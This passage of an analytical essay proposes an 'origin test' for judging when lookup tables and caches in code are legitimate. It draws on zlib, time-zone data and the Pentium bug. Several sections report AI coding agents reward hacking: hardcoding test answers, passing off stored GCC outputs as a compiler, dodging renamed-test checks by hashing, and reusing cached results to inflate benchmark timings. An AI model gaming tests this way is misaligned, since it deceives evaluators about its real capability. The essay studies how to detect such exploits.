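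The project's prompt also forbids the practice with the instruction "Do not cache or reuse previous results", so the code has to run in full each time. This rule is simple to follow, but it also bans sound memoization. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), where another coding agent built a cache of this kind, the instructions are more specific and rule out caching based on the identity of the input. Benchmarks can also make address keys useless, as *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) does by copying the inputs and controlling where they go in memory.

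### Deciding what belongs in a key

Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali (2026) describe a more careful key in *Inference Validation for Regulated AI*. They work at MasterControl, which makes quality management software for drug and medical device companies. Their tool, Runway, measures how fast language models run on different machines and with different serving software, known as engines, and stores each measurement so that nobody has to repeat it. They require anything that changes a result to change either its storage path or its fingerprint.

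Runway reuses a measurement only if a file exists at the right path and the fingerprint matches. The path includes the set of prompts, the machine, the model, the engine and its version, the input and output lengths, and the number of simultaneous requests. The fingerprint covers four other settings, such as how long the test lasts.

Runway records the engine's detailed configuration but doesn't compare it or, by default, include it in the path. Someone who changes the configuration is supposed to give the run an experiment name, which becomes part of the path. If they forget, they could get a measurement for the old configuration, and the error could be large. In one set of tests, the team attributes a 2.55-fold increase in speed to a single engine setting. For larger planned comparisons, Runway does check that no two configurations would write to the same place.

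Even a complete key can't make a measurement repeatable. Running the same test twice gives slightly different times, so Runway's cache stores only one of the possible results. In a comparison of two machines across 80 combinations of settings, the newer one was slower in a single case. Akre and colleagues can't tell whether that difference is real, because they measured each combination only once.

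## The origin test and the argument for it

With a complete key, a program reuses a stored result only where it applies. But a program can have a complete key and true rows without being able to work out any of the answers itself, like the table that Codex submitted as a C compiler. The origin test therefore looks at how the values got into the table:

A table passes the origin test if the program's own general code path computed every value in it from an input with that value's key.

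The memoized Fibonacci program passes the origin test because it adds a row only after computing the result. If someone types in the same rows, the table fails, even though every value is right. An empty table and a program with no table both pass, because neither has any stored values. The test checks only where stored answers came from, so a useless program can pass it.

### Three readings of "came from"

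The definition leaves open what "came from" means. There are at least three ways to read it:

- History: the general path did produce each value.
- Rerun: the general path would produce each value if it ran now.
- Refill: if someone changed the general path and refilled the table, the values would change to match.

Refilling here means deleting all saved tables, then rebuilding the program from its source code and restarting it. Values typed into the source code come back unchanged.

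These readings can give different answers for rows of the same table. Here is a longer version of the tax program from the previous section. The rate was 20% on Monday and is 25% today:

```
table = {200: 50.0, 400: 100.0}     # typed in today
table.update(load("tax.table"))     # Monday's run saved {100: 20.0}

def rate():
    return 0.25                     # returned 0.20 on Monday

def tax(price):
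    if price not in table:
        table[price] = price * rate()
    return table[price]

tax(300)                            # 75.0, computed and stored now
```

Suppose the programmer worked out the tax on 200 by hand but got the tax on 400 by running the program and pasting its answer into the source code.

| Row | Where the value came from | History | Rerun | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 75.0) | general path, today | yes | yes | yes |
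| (100, 20.0) | general path, Monday | yes | no | yes |
| (400, 100.0) | general path, today, then pasted in | yes | yes | no |
| (200, 50.0) | worked out by hand | no | yes | no |

A refill would correct the row for 100, which is wrong today. The row for 400 is correct at the current rate, but if the rate rises to 30%, it will still give 100.0 after a refill, when the tax should be 120.0.

The rerun reading is Grimm and colleagues' validity condition, with the general path as the function. If the origin test meant only this, it would add nothing to that condition. Only the history and refill readings are about origin.

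The history reading is the most natural one, and the argument below uses it. But as the row for 100 shows, a result that the general path produced may no longer be right. Caching tools deal with this by checking whether the code has changed. For example, the Python library joblib can save a function's results to disk. According to joblib's *On demand recomputing*, it decides whether a stored result is usable by comparing the function's current code with the code that produced the result. That check wouldn't catch the outdated result in the tax program, where only rate() has changed.

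Another tool, ccache, stores the output of C and C++ compilers and reuses it when the same compilation is repeated. By default, its key includes the size of the compiler's program file and the time it was last modified, so upgrading the compiler normally causes cache misses. Users can have ccache hash the whole compiler instead, which is slightly slower, or turn the check off, which the manual recommends only to people who know what they are doing.

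The refill reading matters most to whoever maintains the program. The Fibonacci code in an earlier section returns −5 for an input of −5, but the correct value in the extended sequence is 5. If a programmer repairs the code and refills the table, the program returns 5. If someone had typed the row (−5, −5) into the source code, the program would still return −5 after the repair.

### The argument in four premises

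The case for accepting a table that passes the origin test rests on four premises:

1. The general path returned every stored value for that value's key.
2. The key captures everything the result depends on.
3. The general path meets the specification.
4. The task asks for right answers, not for the work to be done afresh.

Let g(x, e) be the result of the general path for the input x under the conditions e, where e stands for everything else that matters, such as settings, files and the version of the code. Suppose the program now receives x under conditions e, and the table has a value v for its key. By premise 1, the general path once returned v for some input x₀ under conditions e₀, and that call had the same key. By premise 2, two calls with the same key have the same result. So

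v = g(x₀, e₀) = g(x, e).

With the table, the program returns exactly what the general path would return now. By premise 3, that answer is right, and by premise 4, the task requires only a right answer. The shortcut is therefore legitimate.

The proof also shows what went wrong with the tax on 100. The general path did return 20.0, so premise 1 holds for that row, but premise 2 fails because the result depends on the rate, which is not in the key. When the key is complete, any table that passes on the history reading also passes on the rerun reading.

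If premise 1 fails for a table, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument. The next section covers such tables. The previous section covered premise 2, and premise 4 is most problematic when a benchmark measures speed. That leaves premises 1 and 3 to discuss.

### Two identical tables

Two programs can each contain the same table of ten inputs and their correct answers. One program computed its answers, while whoever wrote the other copied them from the test file. Both programs give the same answers for those ten inputs, so why should it matter where the answers came from?

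The origin of the rows matters when the programs get an eleventh input, which is in neither table. Each program then has to use its general path, if it has one. In the program that computed its rows, that path has already produced ten right answers, and a faulty one would probably have got some of them wrong. The other program's copied rows are no evidence about its general path, because they would be right however bad that path was.

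Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose we start out thinking that a general path is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a wrong one has a 1 in 10 chance of getting all ten answers right. After seeing the computed table, we should put the probability that the path is right at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

After seeing the copied table, we should leave it at 0.5.

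Philosophers of science have a similar debate about theories. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes a widespread belief that evidence supports a theory less if people already knew it when they proposed the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls such evidence an "accommodation". *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues against Maher that the order of events does not matter in itself. The date seems irrelevant for tables too, because the strength of the evidence depends on whether a faulty general path could have produced the wrong value. Computed rows are therefore weaker evidence if the programmer kept adjusting the general path until it passed those ten tests.

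Copying can also be a bad sign, since a programmer with a working general path has little reason to copy answers. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected by hand 700 solutions from a model trained to solve competitive programming problems, four for each of 175 problems. In 56 of them, the model had hardcoded answers to the sample inputs, and in four more it returned a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 solutions, 59 failed all the hidden tests, while 565 of the other 640 (88%) passed. Hardcoded answers were therefore a good sign that the program had no working general path. This doesn't show that hardcoding caused the failures, since the model may have resorted to it mainly on problems it could not solve.

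The one exception contained a correct general algorithm as well as the stored sample answers, so deleting those answers would change nothing except perhaps the running time. They fail the origin test on the history reading but pass it on the rerun reading.

### Answers hidden inside the function

Someone could try to get around premise 1 by moving the hardcoded answers into the function that fills the table. *Countdown-Code* includes a program that a trained version of the model Qwen3-8B wrote for a problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The two visible tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]:

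```
def sum_squares(lst):
    if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 6
    elif lst == [1, 4, 9]:
        return 14
    else:
        return 0
```

If we memoized this function and ran the two tests, the resulting memo table would fail the origin test. The table would hold the answers 6 and 14, both of which the function returned, but to pass, they must be answers that the general path would return. The general path is the part of the function that works without looking anything up. Since the two comparisons amount to a lookup table, the general path here is just the last line, which returns 0 for every input.

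The line in the Fibonacci program that returns n for inputs below 2 also answers particular inputs directly, but the rest of the computation relies on it. Without that line, the recursion would never stop. Deleting the comparison with [1, 2, 3], by contrast, would not change the function's answer for any other list.

The example also shows that two right answers are weak evidence of how a function handles other inputs. A function that adds up the list would also return 6 and 14, although the name sum_squares suggests that the calculation should involve squares.

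### When the general path is wrong

A table that passes the origin test is only as good as the general code that filled it. *Countdown-Code* has a second example from HumanEval, where the task is to find the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the answer was 1 each time. A trained version of Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment explaining that this was to make the test pass.

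If we memoize this function and call it with 3, 7 and 10, the table holds 1 for all three inputs. The function computed each value without a lookup, and it would return the same values now. If we changed it to return 2 and refilled the table, all three rows would change to 2. The table therefore passes the origin test on every reading, but the right answer for 10 is 5, so the argument fails at premise 3.

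Functions like this can score well when most tests expect the same answer. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of AI agents on tasks from 147 environments, each with its own grading program. In one environment, the agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format that web browsers can run. A program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest program's score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. The researchers had to fix flaws of this general kind in 16 environments, but lookup tables in only two. At least in their project, the problem that the origin test can detect was the rarer one.

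A serious general path can also fall short of the specification. Zhao and colleagues ran their SpecBench tests for C compilers on Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision and checked its work with a standard collection of over 900 C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one with a "break" statement outside any loop. The standard collection doesn't test for this, because all its programs are valid. If someone used this compiler through ccache, every stored output would pass the origin test, including the outputs for programs it should have rejected.

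### A cache and a dictionary in the Qwen study

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains a clear example of each kind of table. The researchers, who work in Alibaba's Qwen team, first trained one of the team's smaller coding models mainly to write correct programs, then trained it by trial and error to write fast ones.

In the second stage, the model wrote many programs for each problem. Feng and colleagues counted how many instructions the processor carried out for each program, because running times vary with whatever else the computer is doing. If N is this count, the program's speed score is C = −log N, so fewer instructions give a higher score. A program that passed all its tests received the reward

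1 + (C − C_min) × (S − 1) / (C_max − C_min).

C_min and C_max are the lowest and highest speed scores among the correct programs for that problem. S, the top reward, is the smaller of 1 + C_max − C_min and 2. The slowest correct program therefore got 1 and the fastest at most 2. A program that failed any test got 0. The model received −0.5 if its code lacked the required function and −1.5 if its reply was in the wrong format.

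For example, suppose three correct programs use 1,000,000, 500,000 and 100,000 instructions. With natural logarithms, their rewards are 1, 1.30 and 2. Then suppose a fourth program passes the tests by looking up stored answers and uses 1,000 instructions. It gets 2, the slowest program stays at 1, and the other two drop to 1.10 and 1.33. The program with the best real algorithm loses two thirds of its bonus above 1, because the reward compares each program with the fastest one.

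On two benchmarks, the training raised the average pass rate by 10 percentage points to 88% and the average efficiency score by 8 points to 84. But Feng and colleagues describe two ways the model exploited the reward.

One was to add Python's lru_cache to a function that checks whether a text is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. In outline, the program looked like this:

```
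class Solution(object):
    @lru_cache(maxsize=None)
    def isPalindrome(self, s):
        cleaned = ...                      # lower case, no punctuation
        return cleaned == cleaned[::-1]    # compare with the reverse
```

Unlike the Fibonacci function, this one never calls itself, so the cache helps only if the function checks the same text again. To get stable measurements, the evaluation script ran each program to warm up the system and then averaged several runs on the same input. It didn't clear the program's memory between runs, so the program did the work once and then looked up the answer, which made its average instruction count far too low.

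The other exploit was a typed-in dictionary of Fibonacci numbers:

```
fib_dict = {0: 0, 1: 1, 2: 1, ..., 29: 514229, 30: 832040}

class Solution(object):
    def fib(self, n):
        return fib_dict[n]
```

Feng and colleagues think the model knew these numbers from its original training data. This program crashes on an input of 31, but the tests covered too few inputs to expose the trick. The researchers report that programs of this kind failed on new inputs and sometimes gave wrong answers.

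The origin test separates the two programs. Every value in the palindrome cache came from the function itself, so the cache passes on all three readings. The Fibonacci dictionary fails on all three because the program has no general path. The model filled the dictionary with numbers it remembered, which some other program must once have calculated.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless call both reward hacking, which is consistent because at least one of the four premises fails in each case. The palindrome cache gives right answers as long as the function does, but the reward was supposed to measure the work of finding them, so premise 4 fails. This is a fault in how the program fits the measurement, and the same line of code could be harmless in a real application. With the dictionary, premise 1 fails, and premise 3 doesn't apply because there is no general path. If the specification stopped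 at 30, the dictionary would cover every valid input. The next section discusses whether such a table needs a general path.

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software, provides another example of a table that passes the origin test and still counts as a hack. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, written by GSO's developers, describes a task to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. GPT-5 wrote a replacement that handled half-precision numbers with a table. These numbers take up 16 bits, so there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 of them, and the program filled in every row with NumPy's own exponential function. For any other type of number, it called the original function.

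The developers complain that the change speeds up only the case that some of the tests measure, and that the replacement lacks other features of the original. In NumPy, for instance, np.exp.at applies the function to selected elements of an array, and an ordinary Python function lacks this feature. The developers do not object to the stored values. The rows have the right origin, but the code around them doesn't do everything the specification requires. The origin test can't detect this because it examines only the rows.

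### A table filled by someone else's program

*GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on consciousness, discusses an imaginary "giant lookup table" that holds every response a human brain would give. Such a table could hardly be right by chance, so the essay asks, "Where did the GLUT come from?" The same question is useful for Codex's C compiler. Its stored outputs passed nearly all the visible tests, so they must have come from something that could compile C. They came from GCC, the widely used compiler already installed on the machine.

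This table fails the origin test because GCC computed its values, and GCC was not part of the program that Codex submitted. The table would pass if the test accepted values computed by any general program. GCC would produce the same outputs again, and if someone changed GCC and the agent repeated the procedure, the outputs would change accordingly. The definition specifies the program's own general path in order to exclude tables like this one.

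The thought experiment with the two tables shows why this condition matters. A table of GCC's correct answers is good evidence that GCC can compile the next program, but GCC will not be available to compile it. That is why the submitted program failed all 299 held-out tests for this task.

ccache makes a useful comparison. It also stores what a real compiler produced and finds it again by a hash, and users can even install it under the name "gcc" so that it takes the compiler's place. But after a miss, ccache runs the real compiler. Its job is to make that compiler faster, so the compiler is properly the general path of the whole system. Codex's job was to write a compiler.

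The two tools also store different things. ccache keeps the compiled program, which can respond to whatever its user types. Codex stored the text that each test program printed, and its "compiler" produced code that always prints this text. This works for a test program that prints the same thing every time, but it would be wrong for a program that asks for two numbers and adds them, even if the cache contained that program.

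Codex could have tried to pass by calling GCC after each miss. One agent in the project of Zarov and colleagues did something similar, submitting a C compiler that produced code that called GCC to do the work. A program like this can handle new inputs, and any answers it stored would come from the path it uses for all of them. But the task was to write a compiler from scratch, so this general path breaks the specification, and premise 3 fails. Running the program on more inputs would not reveal the problem, since the answers are right. Zarov and colleagues therefore check the source code and how the program is built, for instance by rejecting programs that can start other programs.

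Codex had earlier written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. If it had instead put the table in front of that compiler, the combined program would have passed at least 97% of the visible tests but still only 43% of the held-out ones, assuming the table contained none of the held-out programs. For at least 44% of the visible tests, the table would have supplied a right answer where the compiler fails. Those rows would fail the origin test on both the rerun reading and the history reading. If Codex had memoized the compiler, the resulting table would have passed the origin test, and the visible score would have stayed at 53%.

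Zarov and colleagues found another table of GCC's answers in their own C compiler task. The task had to make GCC available because the agents' compilers relied on it for the last steps of building a program. The graders knew that agents might store answers, so they also tested each compiler on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around this by removing comments and spacing from each program, replacing every name with a placeholder, and using a hash of the result as the key. Its table had a match for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

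The graders then made edits that changed this key, such as adding unnecessary brackets or writing a constant differently. The share of misses rose from 0% to 98.6%. A real compiler with a cache would also miss after such edits, but it would then compile the program and get the same result, only more slowly.

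## Legitimate tables that the program did not compute

Many good programs contain tables that their own code did not compute. A program that checks files for damage may have 256 numbers typed into its source code, and a calendar program needs a long list of official time-zone rules. These tables fail a strict version of the origin test, so they need a different justification.

### The CRC-32 table in zlib

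CRC-32 is a method for detecting accidental changes to data. It turns a file of any length into a 32-bit number, which a program can store with the file and compute again later. The compression library zlib uses it, and in outline the calculation is:

```
def crc32(data):
    crc = 0xFFFFFFFF
    for byte in data:
        crc = table[(crc ^ byte) & 0xFF] ^ (crc >> 8)
    return crc ^ 0xFFFFFFFF
```

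The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16. The symbol ^ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and >> 8 drops the last eight bits. The key is always a number from 0 to 255, because & 0xFF keeps only the last eight bits.

Debian's *crc32.c*, a copy of the source file that Mark Adler wrote for zlib, also contains the code that computes the rows. In Python it would look like this:

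```
def row(i):
    p = i
    for step in range(8):
        if p % 2 == 1:
            p = (p >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320
        else:
            p = p >> 1
    return p
```

Here is the calculation for row 1, which starts with p = 1:

| Step | Last bit of p before the step | p after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0xEDB88320 |
| 2 | 0 | 0x76DC4190 |
| 3 | 0 | 0x3B6E20C8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0x1DB71064 |
| 5 | 0 | 0x0EDB8832 |
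| 6 | 0 | 0x076DC419 |
| 7 | 1 | 0xEE0E612C |
| 8 | 0 | 0x77073096 |

The result matches row 1 in a source file from Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, where the whole table appears as literals.

In a normal build of zlib, the compiler skips the code that computes the CRC tables. It reads them as literals from a separate file, crc32.h, which is marked in its opening comment as generated by crc32.c. Building with DYNAMIC_CRC_TABLE makes the library compute the tables when it first needs them, and building with MAKECRCH turns crc32.c into a small program that writes a new crc32.h.

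Other projects arrange this differently. Apple's copy of the compression program gzip comes with a separate program that prints the 256 values as C literals. Code from Google for the PNG image format builds the table in a function that the compiler can run while it builds the program. The difference matters if someone changes the constant 0xEDB88320:

| Version | When the rows get their values | Rows after changing the constant and rebuilding |
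|---|---|---|
| zlib, normal build | when a developer regenerates crc32.h | old |
| zlib with DYNAMIC_CRC_TABLE | at first use | new |
| gzip | when a developer runs the separate program | old |
| Google's PNG code | during the build or when the program runs | new |

### Whether a generator counts as the program's own code

The normal build of zlib fails a strict reading of the origin test because the finished library can't compute the rows of its CRC table. The same library passes if it is built with DYNAMIC_CRC_TABLE. That difference seems unreasonable, since both versions use identical values. A better rule counts a generator as part of the program if the repository contains everything the generator needs and running it reproduces the stored rows exactly.

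The rule has to cover everything the generator needs. Otherwise it would allow the table that Codex submitted as a C compiler, because Codex could have kept a script that runs GCC on each test program and stores the output. The script would reproduce the table, but GCC would still be compiling the programs. zlib's generator, by contrast, needs only a few lines of arithmetic and one constant.

Keeping a generator in the repository doesn't guarantee that anyone runs it. If someone changed the constant in crc32.c and forgot to regenerate crc32.h, the main table would keep its old values, while the functions that combine two CRCs would use the new constant. An automatic check that regenerates the file and compares it with the stored copy would catch the mismatch.

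A generator that stays in the repository also can't compute a missing entry when the finished library runs. zlib's table has no missing entries, because it has a row for each of the 256 possible values of a byte. If someone deleted one row, the other 255 would still come from the generator, but the library would need the missing row for about 98% of random 1,000-byte files.

Users can also check the table without trusting zlib's generator. W3C's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification* (1996) includes sample code for CRC-32 and refers to two international standards for the formal definition. A programmer could write a second generator from these and compare all 256 rows.

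The rows must also be consistent with each other. Row 3, for example, must equal row 1 ^ row 2, and 0x77073096 ^ 0xEE0E612C is 0x990951BA, the value in Chromium's table. Rows 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 determine all the others in the same way, so this check would expose a typing error in any single row. Running crc32 on a short text is a much weaker check, because a text of nine characters uses at most nine of the 256 rows.

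### Values from an outside authority

The constant 0xEDB88320 in zlib encodes a polynomial that the standards prescribe. Somebody had to type it in, and no code in zlib computes it. Any generator eventually depends on typed-in values like this.

Another literal in crc32.c comes from measurement. On some ARM processors, zlib works through long data in batches of 3,990 words, a number Adler chose by timing the code on one processor. The next line contains 0xA10D3D0C, which was computed from 3,990, according to the comment. A poor batch size would only make the library slower, but changing the batch size without recomputing the second number would make it return wrong answers. The second number therefore needs a generator or a check.

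Physical constants are a more familiar example. The definition of the metre fixes the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. Newton's gravitational constant comes from experiments, and the international committee CODATA revised its recommended value from 6.67408 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2014 to 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2018. A program that predicts orbits can't work out either number, but it still computes the orbits, so the constants are inputs to its general path and not stored answers.

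Time-zone data is harder to classify, because the stored value often is the answer. If someone asks how far Madrid's clocks are ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter, the program looks up "one hour" and returns it. If a programmer replaced the table with a calculation from longitude, allowing one hour for every 15 degrees, the program would return zero for Madrid, which is less than 4 degrees west of Greenwich. The program would compute every answer, but many would be wrong, because governments set the time and don't always base it on longitude.

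In this case the specification is itself a table. The source of the values still matters, but they should come from the official rules, not from the program, which needs a new copy when a government changes them. Michie's scheme, at least in Popplestone's summary, allowed such a table, since someone could set up the rote part independently of the rule.

Some constants need more precision than the program's own arithmetic provides. Ordinary floating-point numbers hold about 16 significant digits. The closest one to π is too small by about 1.2246 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is also the sine of that number. A program that stores π only to ordinary precision would compute this sine by subtracting the number from itself, and would get zero. Mathematical libraries therefore store π in two or more parts, with the digits that don't fit in the first part held in the others. Someone had to compute those digits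 with more precise software, but anyone can check them against published values of π.

### Tables that cover every permitted input

The largest signed 64-bit integer is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. The Fibonacci number F(92) is 7,540,113,804,746,346,429, which fits, but F(93) is too large. A function that returns Fibonacci numbers in this format can therefore be correct only for inputs 0 to 92, and a table with 93 rows can hold all the answers.

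A general path would not do any better here. In Java, sums that are too large wrap around to negative numbers, so given an input of 93, the code would add F(91) and F(92) and return −6,246,583,658,587,674,878, which is wrong.

Programmers do write tables that hold every answer. *2024-04-24 Daily Challenge* (2024) is a blogger's solution to a problem on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The problem asks for T(n), the nth number in the Tribonacci sequence, for n from 0 to 37. Each number in the sequence is the sum of the previous three. The solution uses a loop to fill a table with all 38 answers, and the loop can run while the compiler builds the program. The inputs stop at 37 because T(37) is 2,082,876,103 and T(38) would not fit in a signed 32-bit integer.

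The Qwen model's dictionary lists Fibonacci numbers for inputs from 0 to 30. Feng and colleagues trained the model partly on 790 LeetCode problems, and the dictionary program uses LeetCode's standard Python layout. It was almost certainly an answer to problem 509. LeetCode's *Fibonacci Number* gives that problem's permitted range as 0 ≤ n ≤ 30, as does *509. Fibonacci Number*, a blog post from April 2025.

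The dictionary therefore has a row for each of the 31 inputs the problem allows. The rows that Feng and colleagues print are right, and if the rest are too, the dictionary solves the problem as LeetCode states it. More tests would not have exposed the hardcoding, because the dictionary would have passed on every allowed input.

Feng and colleagues object to a general practice, writing programs that fail on new inputs, and use the Fibonacci program as their example. A new input to that program would have to be 31 or more, which is outside LeetCode's range. If the researchers left the range out of the problem they gave the model, the specification covered every whole number from zero up, and the dictionary was wrong for nearly all of them. If they included it, the criticism doesn't apply to this dictionary.

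It could still be a fair criticism of what the model was learning. Most programming problems have far too many permitted inputs for a table. A model that gets a high reward for recalling 31 answers may do the same on a problem where it can recall only the answers to the tests. The researchers wanted to teach the model to find faster algorithms, and this program contains none.

Ordinary code also has an advantage if someone later extends the range. The solution in the April blog post uses a short loop and 32-bit integers, so it gives correct answers up to F(46), 16 inputs further than the dictionary. From F(47) on, the sum overflows and the result is undefined in C++, whereas the dictionary stops with an error when it has no answer.

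### The Pentium division bug

A table can also come from a legitimate source and be wrong. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a lookup table to divide. Its method resembles long division but works in base 4 and allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the processor looks up a digit of the quotient, subtracts that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by 4. Negative digits let it correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large, but not a 0 that should have been a 2.

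The key consists of seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor, so the table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. Only 1,066 of these were meant to hold values, according to the *Byte* magazine article *Core Technologies* (1995). The unused cells held 0, and so did a few cells that should have held 2.

Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through a case where the divisor is close to 1.125 and the remainder is close to 3. The correct digit is 2, which leaves 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, and multiplying by 4 gives 3 for the next step. With a 0 in the table, the processor subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4 to get 12. That is too large for the part of the circuit that holds the remainder, which treats it as −4. The processor then skips the next subtraction too, and the original remainder of 3 is lost from the calculation.

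One of the worst cases is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The answer is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

For years, the usual count of missing entries in the Pentium's division table was five. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope, worked out the table from the transistor pattern and found 16 missing entries. The processor can reach only five of them, so the other 11 never cause an error.

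The cause is also disputed. In a passage that Shirriff quotes, Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), explains that Intel first generated the table and then used a script to load it into the chip, and that an error in the script left out a few entries. On this account, the calculation that produced the table was sound.

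Shirriff thinks the table was wrong before anyone copied it. The missing cells lie along a boundary that Intel seems to have placed 1/8 too low. Several other boundaries do need to move down by that amount, because the processor rounds the remainder down before it looks up a digit, but this one should not have moved. A copying error would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Pratt had suspected the same mistake, and the evidence from the chip makes it the better explanation.

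The two accounts call for different checks, because comparing the chip with the original table would have revealed entries lost by a script but not errors in the original table itself. Intel built a circuit into the Pentium to confirm that the table held the intended values, but Shirriff points out that it was useless here because the intended values were wrong. On Shirriff's account, the faulty table would pass the origin test if we count Intel's generator as part of the design.

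Ordinary testing was unlikely to find the bug, since only about one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Pratt adds that designers who believe a cell is unreachable won't write a test for it. Checking the table directly is much more practical, because it has only 2,048 cells and the mathematics determines which digits each one may hold. Edelman (1996) describes Bryant's method for doing this, which checks that the remainder always stays within the range from which the division can continue, and so doesn't rely on the program that generated the table.

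Intel's repair also had little to do with where the table's values came from. Shirriff found that Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, instead of correcting only the missing ones. Most of those cells have no correct digit, because the division never reaches them. The new table contains hundreds of values that nobody calculated, but it uses less circuitry than the old one and gives correct quotients.

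### Coverage and independent checks

Two properties can justify a table without any appeal to its origin. Let s(x) be the answer that the specification requires for an input x. A table is enough by itself if:

1. it has a row for every input that the specification permits, and
2. someone has checked every row against s(x) without relying on whatever produced the table.

The program then returns s(x) for every permitted input, so it needs no general path. In the argument for the origin test, these two properties replace the premises that the general path returned every stored value and that it meets the specification. The argument still holds only if the key is complete and the task requires only right answers.

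The CRC-32 table covers all the inputs it needs to, and it can be checked. The Fibonacci dictionary covers LeetCode's range, and anyone can check it by confirming the first two rows and doing 29 additions. The original Pentium table was missing entries, and nobody had checked it properly against the mathematics. Time-zone tables are easy to check against the official rules, but their entries for future dates are correct only until a government changes those rules.

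Anyone could check the rows of Codex's table of compiler outputs by running the test programs through GCC, but no table could cover every valid C program, because there are infinitely many.

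## Caches that distort a speed measurement

A strict origin test rejects the tables in zlib and in calendar programs, although they are good code. A cache that the program fills entirely by its own general path can pass that test and still defeat the purpose of the task, even if it uses a complete key and returns only correct answers. This is a risk whenever the task is to make a computation faster and the tester times it on the same input many times, because the task then requires fresh work on each run as well as right answers.

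### How repeated runs inflate a speedup

Testers usually time many runs and take the average. Suppose a computation takes 10 ms, a lookup takes 0.001 ms, and the tester times 100 runs on one input. Without a cache, the runs take 1,000 ms. With a cache, the program does 100 lookups but only one computation, so the runs take 100 × 0.001 + 10 = 10.1 ms. The program appears to be 99 times as fast, although the computation itself still takes 10 ms.

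Many testers also start with a few untimed runs, because a program's first runs are often slower. If even one of these uses the same input as the timed runs, the cache holds the answer before timing begins. The 100 timed runs then take 0.1 ms, and the speedup is 10,000-fold. If all the inputs are different, every lookup misses and the cache gives no speedup.

| Timed runs | Without a cache | With a cache | Speedup |
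|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on one input | 1,000 ms | 10.1 ms | 99 |
| 1,000 on one input | 10,000 ms | 11 ms | 909 |
| 100 on one input, after an untimed run | 1,000 ms | 0.1 ms | 10,000 |
| 100 on different inputs | 1,000 ms | 1,000.1 ms | 1.0 |

The cached program is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the tester's choices. Timing more runs normally makes a result more reliable, but here it raises the measured speedup from 99 to 909.

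In general, let c be the time for the computation, l the time for a lookup, and h the hit rate, meaning the share of timed runs that are hits. The average time per run is l + (1 − h)c, so

speedup = c / (l + (1 − h)c).

When every timed run is a hit, h = 1 and the average is l, regardless of c. An algorithm that took 5 ms instead of 10 would appear no faster, because both versions would average 0.001 ms. The palindrome cache in the Qwen study had the advantage of being timed only on hits.

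### Answers computed before the clock starts

Nvidia's researchers found the same trick when they built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 problems in writing kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. They had AI agents write fast solutions as a standard for later entries. The benchmark checks a kernel's output, then does ten warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, and repeats this timing procedure three times.

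Some of the agents' programs computed the result during the correctness check, stored it in a global dictionary, and copied it during the timed runs. The researchers caught 67 submissions (1.6%) that reused outputs like this. They rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploits of all kinds. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required.

A program can reuse an answer without a lookup table. One submission recorded its operations during a first pass to replay them later. That pass calculated the right answer and left it in the output memory, but the recording missed the calculation. The replays in the timed runs therefore did no work, and the answer from the first pass was still there. *SOL-ExecBench* classifies this case as hiding work from the timer, although it has the same effect as a cache.

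The benchmark defends against caching in several ways. It checks correctness on several random inputs and runs each submission in its own process. Before every timed run, it copies the inputs to new addresses, so a cache keyed by memory address won't find a match. It also overwrites the processor's hardware cache before each timed run, so that data from the previous run can't speed up the next.

These steps don't stop every cache. A copied input has the same contents as the original, so a cache key computed from the contents would still match. Computing the key requires reading the input, but this may take much less time than the real calculation. To catch harder cases like this, the benchmark has a language model read the code of every submission before running it. A person also reviews any solution that might become part of the standard.

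The scoring method provides another way to detect a cache. For each problem, the researchers estimate the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work:

T_limit = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

If T_ref is the time of the standard solution and T the time of the new one, the score is

(T_ref − T_limit) / ((T − T_limit) + (T_ref − T_limit)).

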